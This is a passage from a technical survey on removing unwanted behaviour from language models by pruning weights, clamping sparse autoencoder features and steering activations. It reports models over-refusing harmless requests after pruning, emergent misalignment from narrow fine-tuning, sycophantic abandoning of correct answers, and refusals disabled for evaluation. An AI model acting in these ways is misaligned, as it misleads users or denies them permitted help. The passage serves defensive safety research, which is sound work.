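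Pruning also made the models more likely to judge harmless requests harmful. When the researchers asked Llama whether such requests were harmful, it answered yes 2 per cent of the time before pruning and 32 per cent afterwards. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figure rose from zero to 8 per cent.

The retain set probably contributed to this. It excluded safety-related prompts, so it had few examples of a model correctly deciding to answer a request that looks risky. Weights needed for that decision would have had no special protection. An engineer could add harmless financial and security questions to the retain set and run the selection again, which Orgad and colleagues did not try. The added questions might also protect some of the weights that harmful answers need.

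The results leave the main question open for ransomware and backup software, because the general coding benchmarks used don't test whether a model can still write encryption tools.

### Controls

Removing tens of thousands of weights might damage a model whichever weights are chosen, so Orgad and colleagues needed to show that their choice mattered. They first removed random weights that matched the chosen ones in size and in number per weight matrix. Most individual weights in a large model have very little effect, and removing these left both harmfulness and general ability essentially unchanged. This rules out the number of removed weights as an explanation for their results.

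A stricter control kept the top-ranked weights in place and removed the next group in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness less than removing the top group did, and the difference was larger in the harder tests. In Llama, removing the next group also damaged instruction following more. In the Qwen models, it damaged instruction following less but reduced harmful answers much less. The ranking is therefore informative even among weights that all score highly.

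The third control used the same rule to remove factual recall. The researchers scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, then measured factual accuracy and harmfulness at many settings. In all three models, the two declined roughly in proportion, and no setting removed much factual recall while leaving harmfulness intact. B-TAP therefore can't separate every function an engineer might choose, and its success with harmful answers depends on how the models organise that function.

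The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a harmful answer scores highly only if it contains specific and relevant information. A model that has lost its factual knowledge would therefore give less harmful answers even if the two functions shared only the weights that store facts. Also measuring the effect on mathematics or grammar would show more clearly how widely factual recall is entangled with the rest of the model.

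The rule can remove something other than its target. In another attempt, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove the ability to recognise harmful requests, using prompts that asked for a yes or no. They found no selective way to do this in Llama, because recognition, factual accuracy and coherence declined together. They describe the removal in Qwen2.5-14B as largely selective, but the pruned model answered no to practically every request, harmful or harmless, and its average on the six reasoning and language tests fell from 66 to 51 per cent. Some of those tests also consist of yes-or-no questions. The rule may have removed the weights for answering yes, because yes was the right answer to every prompt in the forget set.

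Orgad and colleagues also compared the weights selected for different kinds of harm. Those for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, and removing weights chosen for one kind of harm reduced harmful answers of almost every other kind. An engineer who wants to remove only ransomware answers should therefore expect to reduce other kinds of harmful answers too. The weights selected for harmful answers and for TriviaQA had almost no overlap, partly because both selections had already excluded weights needed to follow ordinary instructions.

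The weights were also spread across many layers. The smallest run of consecutive layers that reproduced the full effect covered half the model in Llama, and even half wasn't enough in the Qwen models. An engineer therefore can't save much effort by searching only part of the network.

### Separability before and after alignment training

The rule worked much better on models that had been through alignment training, the stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues measured separability as the largest reduction in harmfulness possible without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. With refusals bypassed, this reduction was 47.5 per cent for the original Llama-3.1-8B (a fall of 0.31 in the harmfulness score) and 92.2 per cent for the aligned version (a fall of 0.53).

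The difference was small for Qwen2.5-14B (93.5 per cent before alignment and 96.3 per cent after). But that model already refused or added warnings in 48 per cent of its responses before its official alignment training, so its earlier training data probably included some refusals.

Published checkpoints from each stage of training OLMo 3, an open model, show the change as it happened. The last column gives the reduction when the researchers also disabled refusals, which they did only for the chat versions.

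| Stage of training | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse. Its refusal rate rose from 46 to 96 per cent, and much of the benefit disappeared when it couldn't refuse. After preference training, pruning impaired harmful answers even when the model couldn't refuse. The unpruned models had similar harmfulness scores in this last test (between 0.60 and 0.64), so their starting points don't explain the difference. The reduction fell from 83.1 to 72.8 per cent in the final stage, but if the engineer can lose 10 points of accuracy,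 the corresponding reductions are 94.1 and 95.6 per cent.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates harmful answering in a smaller, more separable set of weights, an effect they call *mechanistic compression*. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, fits this account. With refusals disabled, pruning within the 5-point limit reduced its harmfulness by only 12.2 per cent.

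These comparisons can't isolate the cause, because each OLMo checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before it. The researchers say that only a controlled experiment could establish what drives the change. They also had to obtain the harmful examples for the base models differently, because those models don't reliably follow instructions. Model size also affected how well the functions could be separated. Among aligned Qwen2.5 models, the researchers could not separate them at 1.5 billion parameters, could do so only with significant trade-offs at 7 billion, and got the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

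Engineers would do better to apply the rule after alignment training, and can expect less from it when the model has never learned to treat the unwanted function differently from the wanted one.

### Emergent misalignment

Engineers can also use the rule before an unwanted behaviour appears. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may suggest illegal street racing to somebody who says they are bored.

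Orgad and colleagues studied this with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Each had 6,000 examples, and for each one they did the following:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this copy answer the other 1,000 prompts, and use its answers as the forget set.
3. Score and remove weights in the original model, which has not had the fine-tuning.
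4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples and compare it with the first copy.

The researchers counted a response as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning, so gibberish did not count. Pruning reduced the rate of emergent misalignment for every model and dataset, while random pruning did not. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour as thoroughly as the unpruned ones, so the removed weights seem to have affected how far that behaviour spread. Pruning weights selected with one dataset often also reduced misalignment from another.

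General ability mostly survived, but there were exceptions. When the researchers selected weights with the extreme-sports data, Qwen2.5-14B did significantly worse on coding.

An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed that the compression of harmful answering explains emergent misalignment, because if a few weights serve all kinds of harm, fine-tuning that engages them in one area could affect the rest. The later results don't fit that explanation well. Removing the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than removing the weights selected for emergent misalignment. The later version treats harmful answering and emergent misalignment as distinct problems.

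### A function missing from the retain set

The rule protects only what the retain set covers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used B-TAP to reduce *sycophancy*, here a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user believes something else. The forget set had 512 examples of a model giving in to a user, and the retain set combined neutral factual questions with general instructions. Their version first excludes the protected weights and then selects the top 1,000 of those remaining in each model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the number removed doesn't depend on the overlap.

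The pruned models were less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of user pressure. Their scores for reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to those of the original models. They could also still learn made-up category labels from examples in the prompt, so they had kept the general ability to use new information.

But the pruned models had become worse at accepting corrections. When their first answer was wrong and an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool pointed to the right one, they changed their answer less often. Neither dataset contained such cases, and none of the general benchmarks revealed the damage.

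Shapira and colleagues tested whether the two behaviours depend on the same weights by repeating the selection with a forget set containing only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with freshly sampled examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, and a control based on factual retrieval gave far less than a third. The two behaviours therefore share a substantial part of their weights, but not all.

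Adding useful corrections to the retain set should protect some of the shared weights, but those weights would then also keep contributing to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues did not test how much of the reduction in sycophancy would remain. They expect separating the two behaviours will probably require further training.

### The mixed weights that remain

Every weight in the protected set stays unchanged, however much it contributes to the unwanted function. In the five-neuron example, protecting n1 leaves nearly half of the forget importance untouched.

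The rule can still succeed if the unwanted function has at least one step of its own. A program may fail completely when one line is missing, and harmful answering in aligned models seems similar. Orgad and colleagues point out that the removed weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. When they kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model collapsed, because a harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and everything else that ordinary answers need.

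If the two functions are a single skill with good and bad uses, there may be no step to remove that the wanted function does not need. With a high $p$, the rule would select almost nothing, and with a low $p$ it would damage both functions, as it did with factual recall. Changing the thresholds can't solve this, because the rule can only keep or delete a whole weight. The engineer would need a different unit, or a way to change a mixed component without deleting it.

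## Selecting and suppressing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder lets engineers remove features instead of neurons. It has many more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so functions that share neurons can each have a separate feature.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used two Gemma-2 models to test whether features are less mixed than neurons. They identified the features and neurons that respond to five kinds of fact, then ran the models on sets of 2,591 facts, varying how many belonged to those kinds. The features were mostly inactive when no relevant facts were present, and their activations rose steadily as the share of relevant facts increased. The neurons were active even without relevant facts, and their average activation changed much less. Part of this difference arises because SAE training penalises activity and a model's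 own training does not.

Even a feature with one clear meaning can serve both wanted and unwanted functions. A feature that responds only to file encryption would be easy to interpret, but the model would use it when writing both ransomware and backup software.

### Selecting features by how often they fire

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, developed the procedure that most later work starts from:

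1. Run the model on the forget set and the retain set, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Discard every feature that is active on more than a set share of retain tokens, for example 1 per cent.
3. Rank the remaining features by how often they are active on the forget set, and select the top few.
4. While the model runs, clamp each selected feature to zero or to a negative value $-c$ whenever it is active.

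The last step changes the activation $x$ to

$$x' = x - (f_i(x) + c)\,d_i \quad \text{if } f_i(x) > 0,$$

and leaves it alone otherwise. With $c = 0$ this is ordinary ablation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and $c$ is 20, the clamp moves the model 22 units along the feature's direction, 11 times as far as ablation would. If the activation is only 0.1, the clamp still moves the model 20.1 units. The damage to ordinary text therefore depends mostly on how often a feature fires there, and hardly at all on how strongly, which is a good reason to filter by frequency. The limit applies to each feature separately, though. Ten features that each fire on 1 per cent of retain tokens could together disturb up to a tenth of them.

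### Removing hazardous biology knowledge

Farrell and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge behind WMDP-bio, the hazardous-biology questions that SAEBench also uses, from the chat models Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. They filtered the questions as SAEBench does, which left 172 of the 1,273 for Gemma-2B. (Even this filter is imperfect, since the model got 39 of the 172 right in every order without seeing the question.)

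The researchers first examined a single feature in Gemma-2B that responds to text about evolution, natural selection and mutations. It activates on a WMDP-bio question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. Clamping the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall at clamp values between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model was as confident in a wrong answer as it had been in the right one. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until −30. When the researchers repeated this with random features active on the same question, some had no effect, and others stopped the model from answering correctly but caused large side effects.

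Farrell and colleagues conclude that removing knowledge requires clamping features to negative values. Setting one feature to zero probably fails because other features, or the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses, carry enough of the same information for the model to still answer correctly. But a negative clamp also makes a large change to the activation that didn't occur in training, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

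To check whether the direction of the push mattered, they used the selected features to determine when to intervene but pushed along the directions of random features. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In Gemma-2B, the random directions worked just as well, so the selected features may have only detected biology questions, and any large push may have been enough to spoil the answers.

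The main comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and clamped 10, 20 or 50 of them. Clamping ten features gave the best balance between forgetting and the increase in prediction loss on web text. The retraining method RMU reached similar levels of forgetting with less damage to accuracy on four MMLU subjects, though feature clamping seemed to raise the loss on web text less.

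Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, later ran both methods on the same model, using SAEBench's limit of about a 1 per cent loss in MMLU accuracy. Within that limit, Farrell and colleagues' rule cut accuracy on the hazardous questions from 100 to 59.2 per cent, and RMU cut it to 50.0 per cent. Selective synaptic dampening, the weight-shrinking method, cut it only to 99.4 per cent.

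Like SAEBench's budget, this one leaves out ordinary biology, where a feature for natural selection is clearly useful. With feature clamping, the model answered about 3 fewer of the 305 MMLU questions correctly. The whole drop was in human ageing, the subject closest to biology, but it is too small to prove anything.

### Ranking by frequency, ratio or difference

Other rules are based on how strongly a feature activates as well as how often. The choice of rule matters a lot, as these four invented features show.

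| Feature | Active on forget tokens | Active on retain tokens | Average activation, forget | Average activation, retain | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 6% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.28 |
| Biology in general | 20% | 3% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Names of toxins | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 80 | 0.04 |
| Numbered lists | 30% | 25% | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.2 | 0.50 |

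The frequency rule with a 1 per cent limit discards the features for general biology and numbered lists, then ranks gene editing first. Ranking by a ratio puts toxin names first, while ranking by a difference puts general biology first and numbered lists second.

Muhamed and colleagues use a ratio of average squared activations. They keep the features with the highest ratios (the top 5 per cent in their biology test) and then select those with the highest squared activation on the forget set, which stops a rare feature like toxin names from winning on its ratio alone. With the same kind of clamp at equal strengths, this selection gave 8 per cent lower accuracy on the hazardous questions, on average, than selection by frequency, at a similar MMLU score. (Their full method also checks each prompt before intervening.)

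Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, use the difference, which they call a contrast score:

$$c_i = \bar z_i^{\,forget} - \bar z_i^{\,retain},$$

where $\bar z_i$ is a feature's average activation on each set. They select between 50 and 500 features with the highest scores and weaken each one according to its score. If $\tilde c_i$ is the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among the selected features, they multiply the feature's activation by $e^{-4\tilde c_i}$. The top feature keeps 1.8 per cent of its strength, and the lowest-ranked one keeps all of it.

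Graded suppression limits the harm from features that barely made the selection, but it can't correct a bad ranking. If the engineer selected the top three features in the table, the rule would cut general biology to 1.8 per cent of its strength and numbered lists to 21 per cent, and leave gene editing untouched. A feature that is very active on everything can have a large difference by chance, but a ratio or a retain threshold would filter it out.

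### The effect of dictionary size

Hatua and colleagues mainly studied how many features an autoencoder should have. They fine-tuned four small models on TOFU's fictional authors, trained autoencoders with 4,000 to 64,000 features on every layer, and suppressed the features for one author at a time. They measured *selectivity*, the increase in prediction loss on the forget set divided by the increase on the retain set. The table gives averages over all layers.

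| Features | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models a great deal, had an uncertain effect on GPT-2 Medium and did not help GPT-2 Small. Results also varied between layers, with no pattern that an engineer could use to choose where to intervene.

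Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries separate the forget and retain features better. The overlap between the two sets fell in the three larger models, but not in proportion to changes in selectivity. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity roughly quadrupled between 8,000 and 16,000 features, while the Jaccard index for all active features fell only from 0.89 to 0.87. In Llama, that index stopped falling at 16,000 features, but selectivity kept rising.

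Better reconstruction could explain some of the improvement. The researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, so any reconstruction error raised the loss on both sets. An error that hurts both sets equally pulls selectivity towards 1, and GPT-2 Large's selectivity was roughly 1 with the small dictionaries. A larger dictionary may have made fewer errors. Selectivity is also a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how much the model forgot. Comparing the dictionaries at the same amount of forgetting, and subtracting the loss caused by reconstruction alone, would resolve both problems.

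### Training features to fit the target

A larger dictionary may still have no feature for something as narrow as one person. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace this to the way autoencoders are trained. If an activation is a sum of unrelated concepts, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_j E_j(1 - C_j),$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of concept $j$'s contribution and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the autoencoder captures. Suppose general English style has $E = 100$ and facts about one author have $E = 1$. Capturing one more per cent of the style then lowers the loss by as much as capturing everything about the author. In a Qwen model, the three strongest directions in ordinary text had about 329 times the variance of the three strongest directions left in the forget set after the researchers removed the ordinary ones.

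Their method, SCALPEL, rewards the autoencoder for finding features specific to the target:

1. Rewrite each author's examples in many forms, such as biographies, quiz questions and translations into another language and back, while keeping names, dates and titles fixed.
2. Train the autoencoder to give similar features to different versions of the same author's material, and different features to retain data and Wikipedia text. One block of features is free to represent what all the text has in common, and only features from the other block are eligible for removal.
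3. Score each eligible feature by its average activation on the author divided by its average activation on ordinary text, with each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's direction.
4. Select the features above a threshold $s_{min}$ and subtract their contributions from the activations while the model runs.

The threshold limits the average change in the model's activations on ordinary text. If every selected feature scores at least 20, that change is at most a twentieth of the features' total average activation on the target, multiplied by the strength of the intervention. But a small change in the wrong direction can still alter the model's answers.

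Zehavi and colleagues tested the method on TOFU with three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. While tuning each method, they measured the average probability of correct answers on two sets of material to keep, minus the probability on the forget set. The table gives the best value found for each.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
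| Contrastive training, one block | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gradient Difference (retraining) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| RMU (retraining) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The contrastive training accounted for nearly all of the improvement and made feature removal perform as well as retraining. The second block added nothing here, although it raised the average score of the top five features in Qwen from 4.0 to 24.5, compared with 1.9 for a standard autoencoder. Higher-scoring features tended to give better trade-offs when the researchers removed them one at a time, but there were many exceptions.

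Despite this improvement, SCALPEL is less general. It needs new training for each new set of targets, whereas an engineer can use a standard autoencoder for any request. Some authors also shared features, so forgetting one author could affect another. The test covered only fine-tuned knowledge, which is the easier kind to remove.

### Testing what a feature does

All these scores measure when a feature is active, which may not predict how it affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes *input features*, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from *output features*, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored highly as both. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

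Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure that effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) got better steering by choosing the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge both what activates a feature and what the feature changes. This method did 30.5 per cent better than Arad and colleagues' filter and 23.2 per cent better than no filter, so in that test Arad and colleagues' filter was slightly worse than not filtering.

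The most direct check is to suppress each candidate feature and test both the wanted and unwanted functions. In a version of this, Farrell and colleagues used gradients to find 20 candidate features for each hazardous question, clamped them to −20 to see whether the answer changed, and discarded any that lost the model more than a few correct answers on unrelated questions. On Gemma-2B, this caused slightly less damage than selecting features by frequency, but choosing features by their effect on test questions risks overfitting to those questions.

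Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, show that a ranking can fail badly without such a check. They looked for features behind *implicit toxicity*, where an image and a text are harmless separately but harmful together. They ranked features by how much each one's response to the pair differed from its responses to the image and the text alone. They then set features to zero and measured the effect with a small classifier that reads the features. The table gives results for LlavaGuard, a safety model for images.

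| Features set to zero | Probability of "implicitly toxic" on toxic pairs | Probability of "harmless" on harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| #8180 | 0 | 0 |
| #8180 and #11594 | 0 | 0.75 |
| #1519 | 0 | 1.00 |

The feature ranked first overall, #15926, had no measurable effect because the classifier didn't use it. Feature #8180 ranked first among those the classifier did use, but removing it destroyed the classification of harmless pairs. Removing feature #1519, which ranked only sixth in that group, eliminated the toxic signal without this damage. The researchers found no such feature in the general model Qwen3.5-9B, where the edits that strongly reduced the signal also made nearly all harmless pairs look toxic.

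Even the success with #1519 should be interpreted cautiously, because harmless pairs looked more harmless after the edit, so the classifier may just have become more inclined to answer "harmless". When Park and colleagues removed their selected directions while LlavaGuard wrote responses, the share of unsafe responses fell only from 95.5 to 92.0 per cent by one judge's count and from 91.0 to 83.5 per cent by another's. The engineer should therefore validate features on the model's own responses.

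### Features and neurons for erasing private facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues also compared neurons and features directly. They taught both Gemma-2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, each phrased six ways, and then tried to erase them. The neuron method deleted all the output weights of the chosen neurons. The feature method, *FeatureErase*, used the autoencoder to find the neurons that each feature's direction depends on most, and deleted only selected weights. The figures are approximate proportions for both models.

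| Test after erasure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails when someone rephrases the question | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Editing features also changed perplexity about a third as much as editing neurons did. The neuron method may have done more damage because it deleted more weights, and the researchers did not compare the methods over a range of strengths. But the neuron edit already erased less than the feature edit, and a weaker one would presumably erase even less. So the result favours features, although a model that gets three in ten unrelated questions wrong would exceed most limits on damage unless it did nearly as badly before the edit.

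In a second comparison, Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on emails from the company Enron and tried to stop them revealing people's email addresses. Suppressing or steering features cut leakage from 5.15 per cent to as low as zero and kept over 99.4 per cent of the models' utility, a better trade-off than editing neurons. But they selected the features that were most active on email addresses in general, without using a retain set to select them. The models may therefore have become worse at writing addresses that users want, such as a company's public contact address. The three question-answering benchmarks used to measure utility would probably not detect this.

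### Finding the source of the damage

When suppressing features harms a wanted function, the cause may be the autoencoder's reconstruction error, a wrongly chosen feature, or a feature that both the wanted and unwanted functions depend on, and each cause has a different remedy.

The engineer can measure *reconstruction error* by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and suppressing nothing. Farrell and colleagues found that this alone raised the chat version of Gemma-2-2B's loss on web text by 0.89, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. Zehavi and colleagues also saw damage before they removed any feature, so they subtract the selected features from the original activation. For example, if an activation has a size of 10 along some direction, the reconstruction captures 9.3 of it, and the unwanted feature supplies 2, then editing the reconstruction leaves 7.3,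 while subtracting from the original leaves 8. Frikha and colleagues limit the error by editing only the latest token at each step.

Subtracting features also leaves in place any part of the unwanted function that the autoencoder missed, which may be why editing raw activations can erase slightly more. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) found this difference when removing people's identities from an image generator, but editing features kept other people's faces closer to the originals (a similarity of 0.85, against 0.72 for editing raw activations).

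Once reconstruction is ruled out, the engineer can suppress the selected features one at a time. If suppressing a feature harms the wanted function and leaves the unwanted one intact, the feature was a wrong choice, and the engineer can drop it from the set. If suppressing it weakens both functions, the feature is probably mixed. A larger dictionary or contrastive training may split it, unless it represents a step that both functions need. The engineer should also test the final set together, because features can interact. For example, removing #11594 along with #8180 undid most of the damage to harmless pairs.

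These tests work best with the features set to zero, because a strong negative clamp can damage the wanted function even if that function doesn't depend on them. If the wanted function stays intact when the whole set is zeroed but not when the set is clamped to −20, the size or direction of the clamp causes the damage.

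## Steering along a direction and what else it moves

Clamping an SAE feature to a strongly negative value pushes the model's activations a long way in one direction. An engineer can do the same without an autoencoder by computing a direction from examples. This saves a lot of work, but nothing in the computation prevents the direction from affecting other functions too.

### The difference-of-means vector

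The engineer takes one set of examples that show a behaviour ($D_+$) and one of examples that don't ($D_-$), runs the model on both, and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_+}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_-}[h(x)].$$

While the model runs, the engineer adds $\alpha v$ to every activation at that layer, using a positive strength $\alpha$ to increase the behaviour and a negative one to reduce it. A variant called *directional ablation* removes the part of each activation $h$ that lies along the vector, replacing $h$ with $h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Adding a vector shifts all activations equally, whether or not the behaviour is present, whereas ablation doesn't change an activation at right angles to the vector.

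Subtracting one average from the other cancels what the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, intended or not. If the ransomware examples mention encryption more often than the ordinary ones do, the vector will point partly towards encryption.

### Overlap with a capability

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first for malicious intent and the second for encryption. The average is (5, 4) on ransomware requests and (1, 1) on ordinary coding requests, so the difference is $v = (4, 3)$. Subtracting $v$ lowers the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 3, even when somebody asks for a backup tool.

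If the engineer knows the direction of the capability, a vector $c$ of length 1, they can *project out* the overlap:

$$v' = v - (c \cdot v)\,c.$$

Here $c$ is (0, 1) and $v'$ is (4, 0), so subtracting $v'$ doesn't change the encryption signal. How much the projection weakens steering against ransomware depends on how later layers produce ransomware. If they respond only to malicious intent, the projection doesn't weaken it at all, because $v$ had an encryption component only by an accident of the examples. But writing ransomware also takes encryption, so suppose they respond to 0.8 times the first coordinate plus 0.6 times the second. The table shows how far subtracting each vector lowers this ransomware signal and the encryption signal.

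| Vector | Ransomware signal | Encryption signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original (4, 3) | −5 | −3 |
| Half the overlap removed (4, 1.5) | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| All the overlap removed (4, 0) | −3.2 | 0 |
| The same, at the original length (5, 0) | −4 | 0 |

Removing all of the overlap reduces the effect by 36 per cent, and removing half reduces it by 18 per cent. Lengthening the vector to (6.25, 0) would recover all of the loss. But in a real model, with thousands of dimensions, a longer vector also moves every other function that overlaps with it further, including those the engineer didn't think to test.

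### Steering compared with prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured such side effects for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two prompt the model and two fine-tune it. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and most were tested on 500 concepts.

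Their benchmark, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the concept, and three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven cover side effects, such as lost fluency, relevance, knowledge and mathematical ability, or more bias, jailbreaks and false refusals. To combine these, the researchers divide each metric's deterioration $\Delta_j$ by the width of its scale $s_j$ and take the average:

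$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\Delta_j}{s_j}.$$

No activation method, at any strength tested, expressed the concepts more clearly than prompting did without also causing a larger combined side effect. The prompts were short instructions that another language model wrote for each concept. One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns a direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. On the larger model, it raised the expression score by 1.30 out of 2, with a combined side effect of 0.12. That could mean a loss of 12 points on all eleven metrics or 44 points on just three, so an engineer who needs to limit the loss of one capability has to check that metric separately.

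The next table gives changes in scores out of 2 for the larger model, on 50 of the concepts. Each steering method runs at the strength that gave its best overall score.

| Method | Concept expression | Relevance to the question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written prompt for each concept | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
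| Difference of means | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The written prompts beat the difference-of-means vector on all three measures. A-PSR expresses the concept more clearly than the prompts but does more damage, so neither is better on every measure. The fixed prompt told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, and its answers lost more relevance than A-PSR's did. Some of the damage therefore comes from the task itself, since an answer about tax law that also has to mention dolphins will be less relevant whichever method is used.

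The ranking doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven metrics equally. When Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, another method beat the written prompts on both effect and side effects in fewer than 0.2 per cent of them. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, the share rose to 11 per cent on the smaller model and 8 per cent on the larger, so steering may still be the better choice for someone who cares about only one or two capabilities.

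Side effects also tended to grow when the prompts were not in English. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector had the same effect in four other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. An engineer who sets the strength using only English prompts could easily exceed the limit on side effects in other languages.

### The effect of strength

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that Goodfire's Auto Steer caused severe damage. This tool turns a plain description of a behaviour into edits of SAE features. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises new values for those features. The researchers tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while two Llama models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another model scored behaviour and coherence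 out of 5.

| Model and measure | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

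Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the steering mechanism, because prompting for the same behaviours caused none. That comparison isn't quite fair, since prompting also changed the behaviour less. The last column is better evidence. On the 8B model, combining the two methods produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone and did less damage, so a larger effect doesn't have to cause more damage.

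The loss of accuracy also varied with the target behaviour. With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy was 61 per cent when the target was concise answers, 32 per cent for humour and 25 per cent for an educational style. The researchers used only the strength that the vendor recommends, and a weaker setting might have kept much of the effect with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the steering strength from 1 to 20 for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. In general, the behaviour grew stronger up to a low or moderate setting and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. An engineer has no reason to choose a setting beyond the peak, because all three get worse there. The peak is hard to predict without running the test. For instance, the distance between the two groups of examples had almost no correlation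 with how well steering worked ($r = -0.05$).

Steering scored about as well as prompting on personality traits (an average of 91 out of 100, against 88) but far worse on imitating public figures (51 against 89). Bas and Novak argue that a steering vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the facts that make an imitation of Marie Curie convincing. They steered every behaviour at the same layer, though, and steering some behaviours at a different layer might have worked better.

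### High ratios from weak effects

Steering can also disturb other safety behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used five methods on three models to remove refusals, reduce hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) or reduce bias, then looked for changes across 18 datasets. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score afterwards, they define

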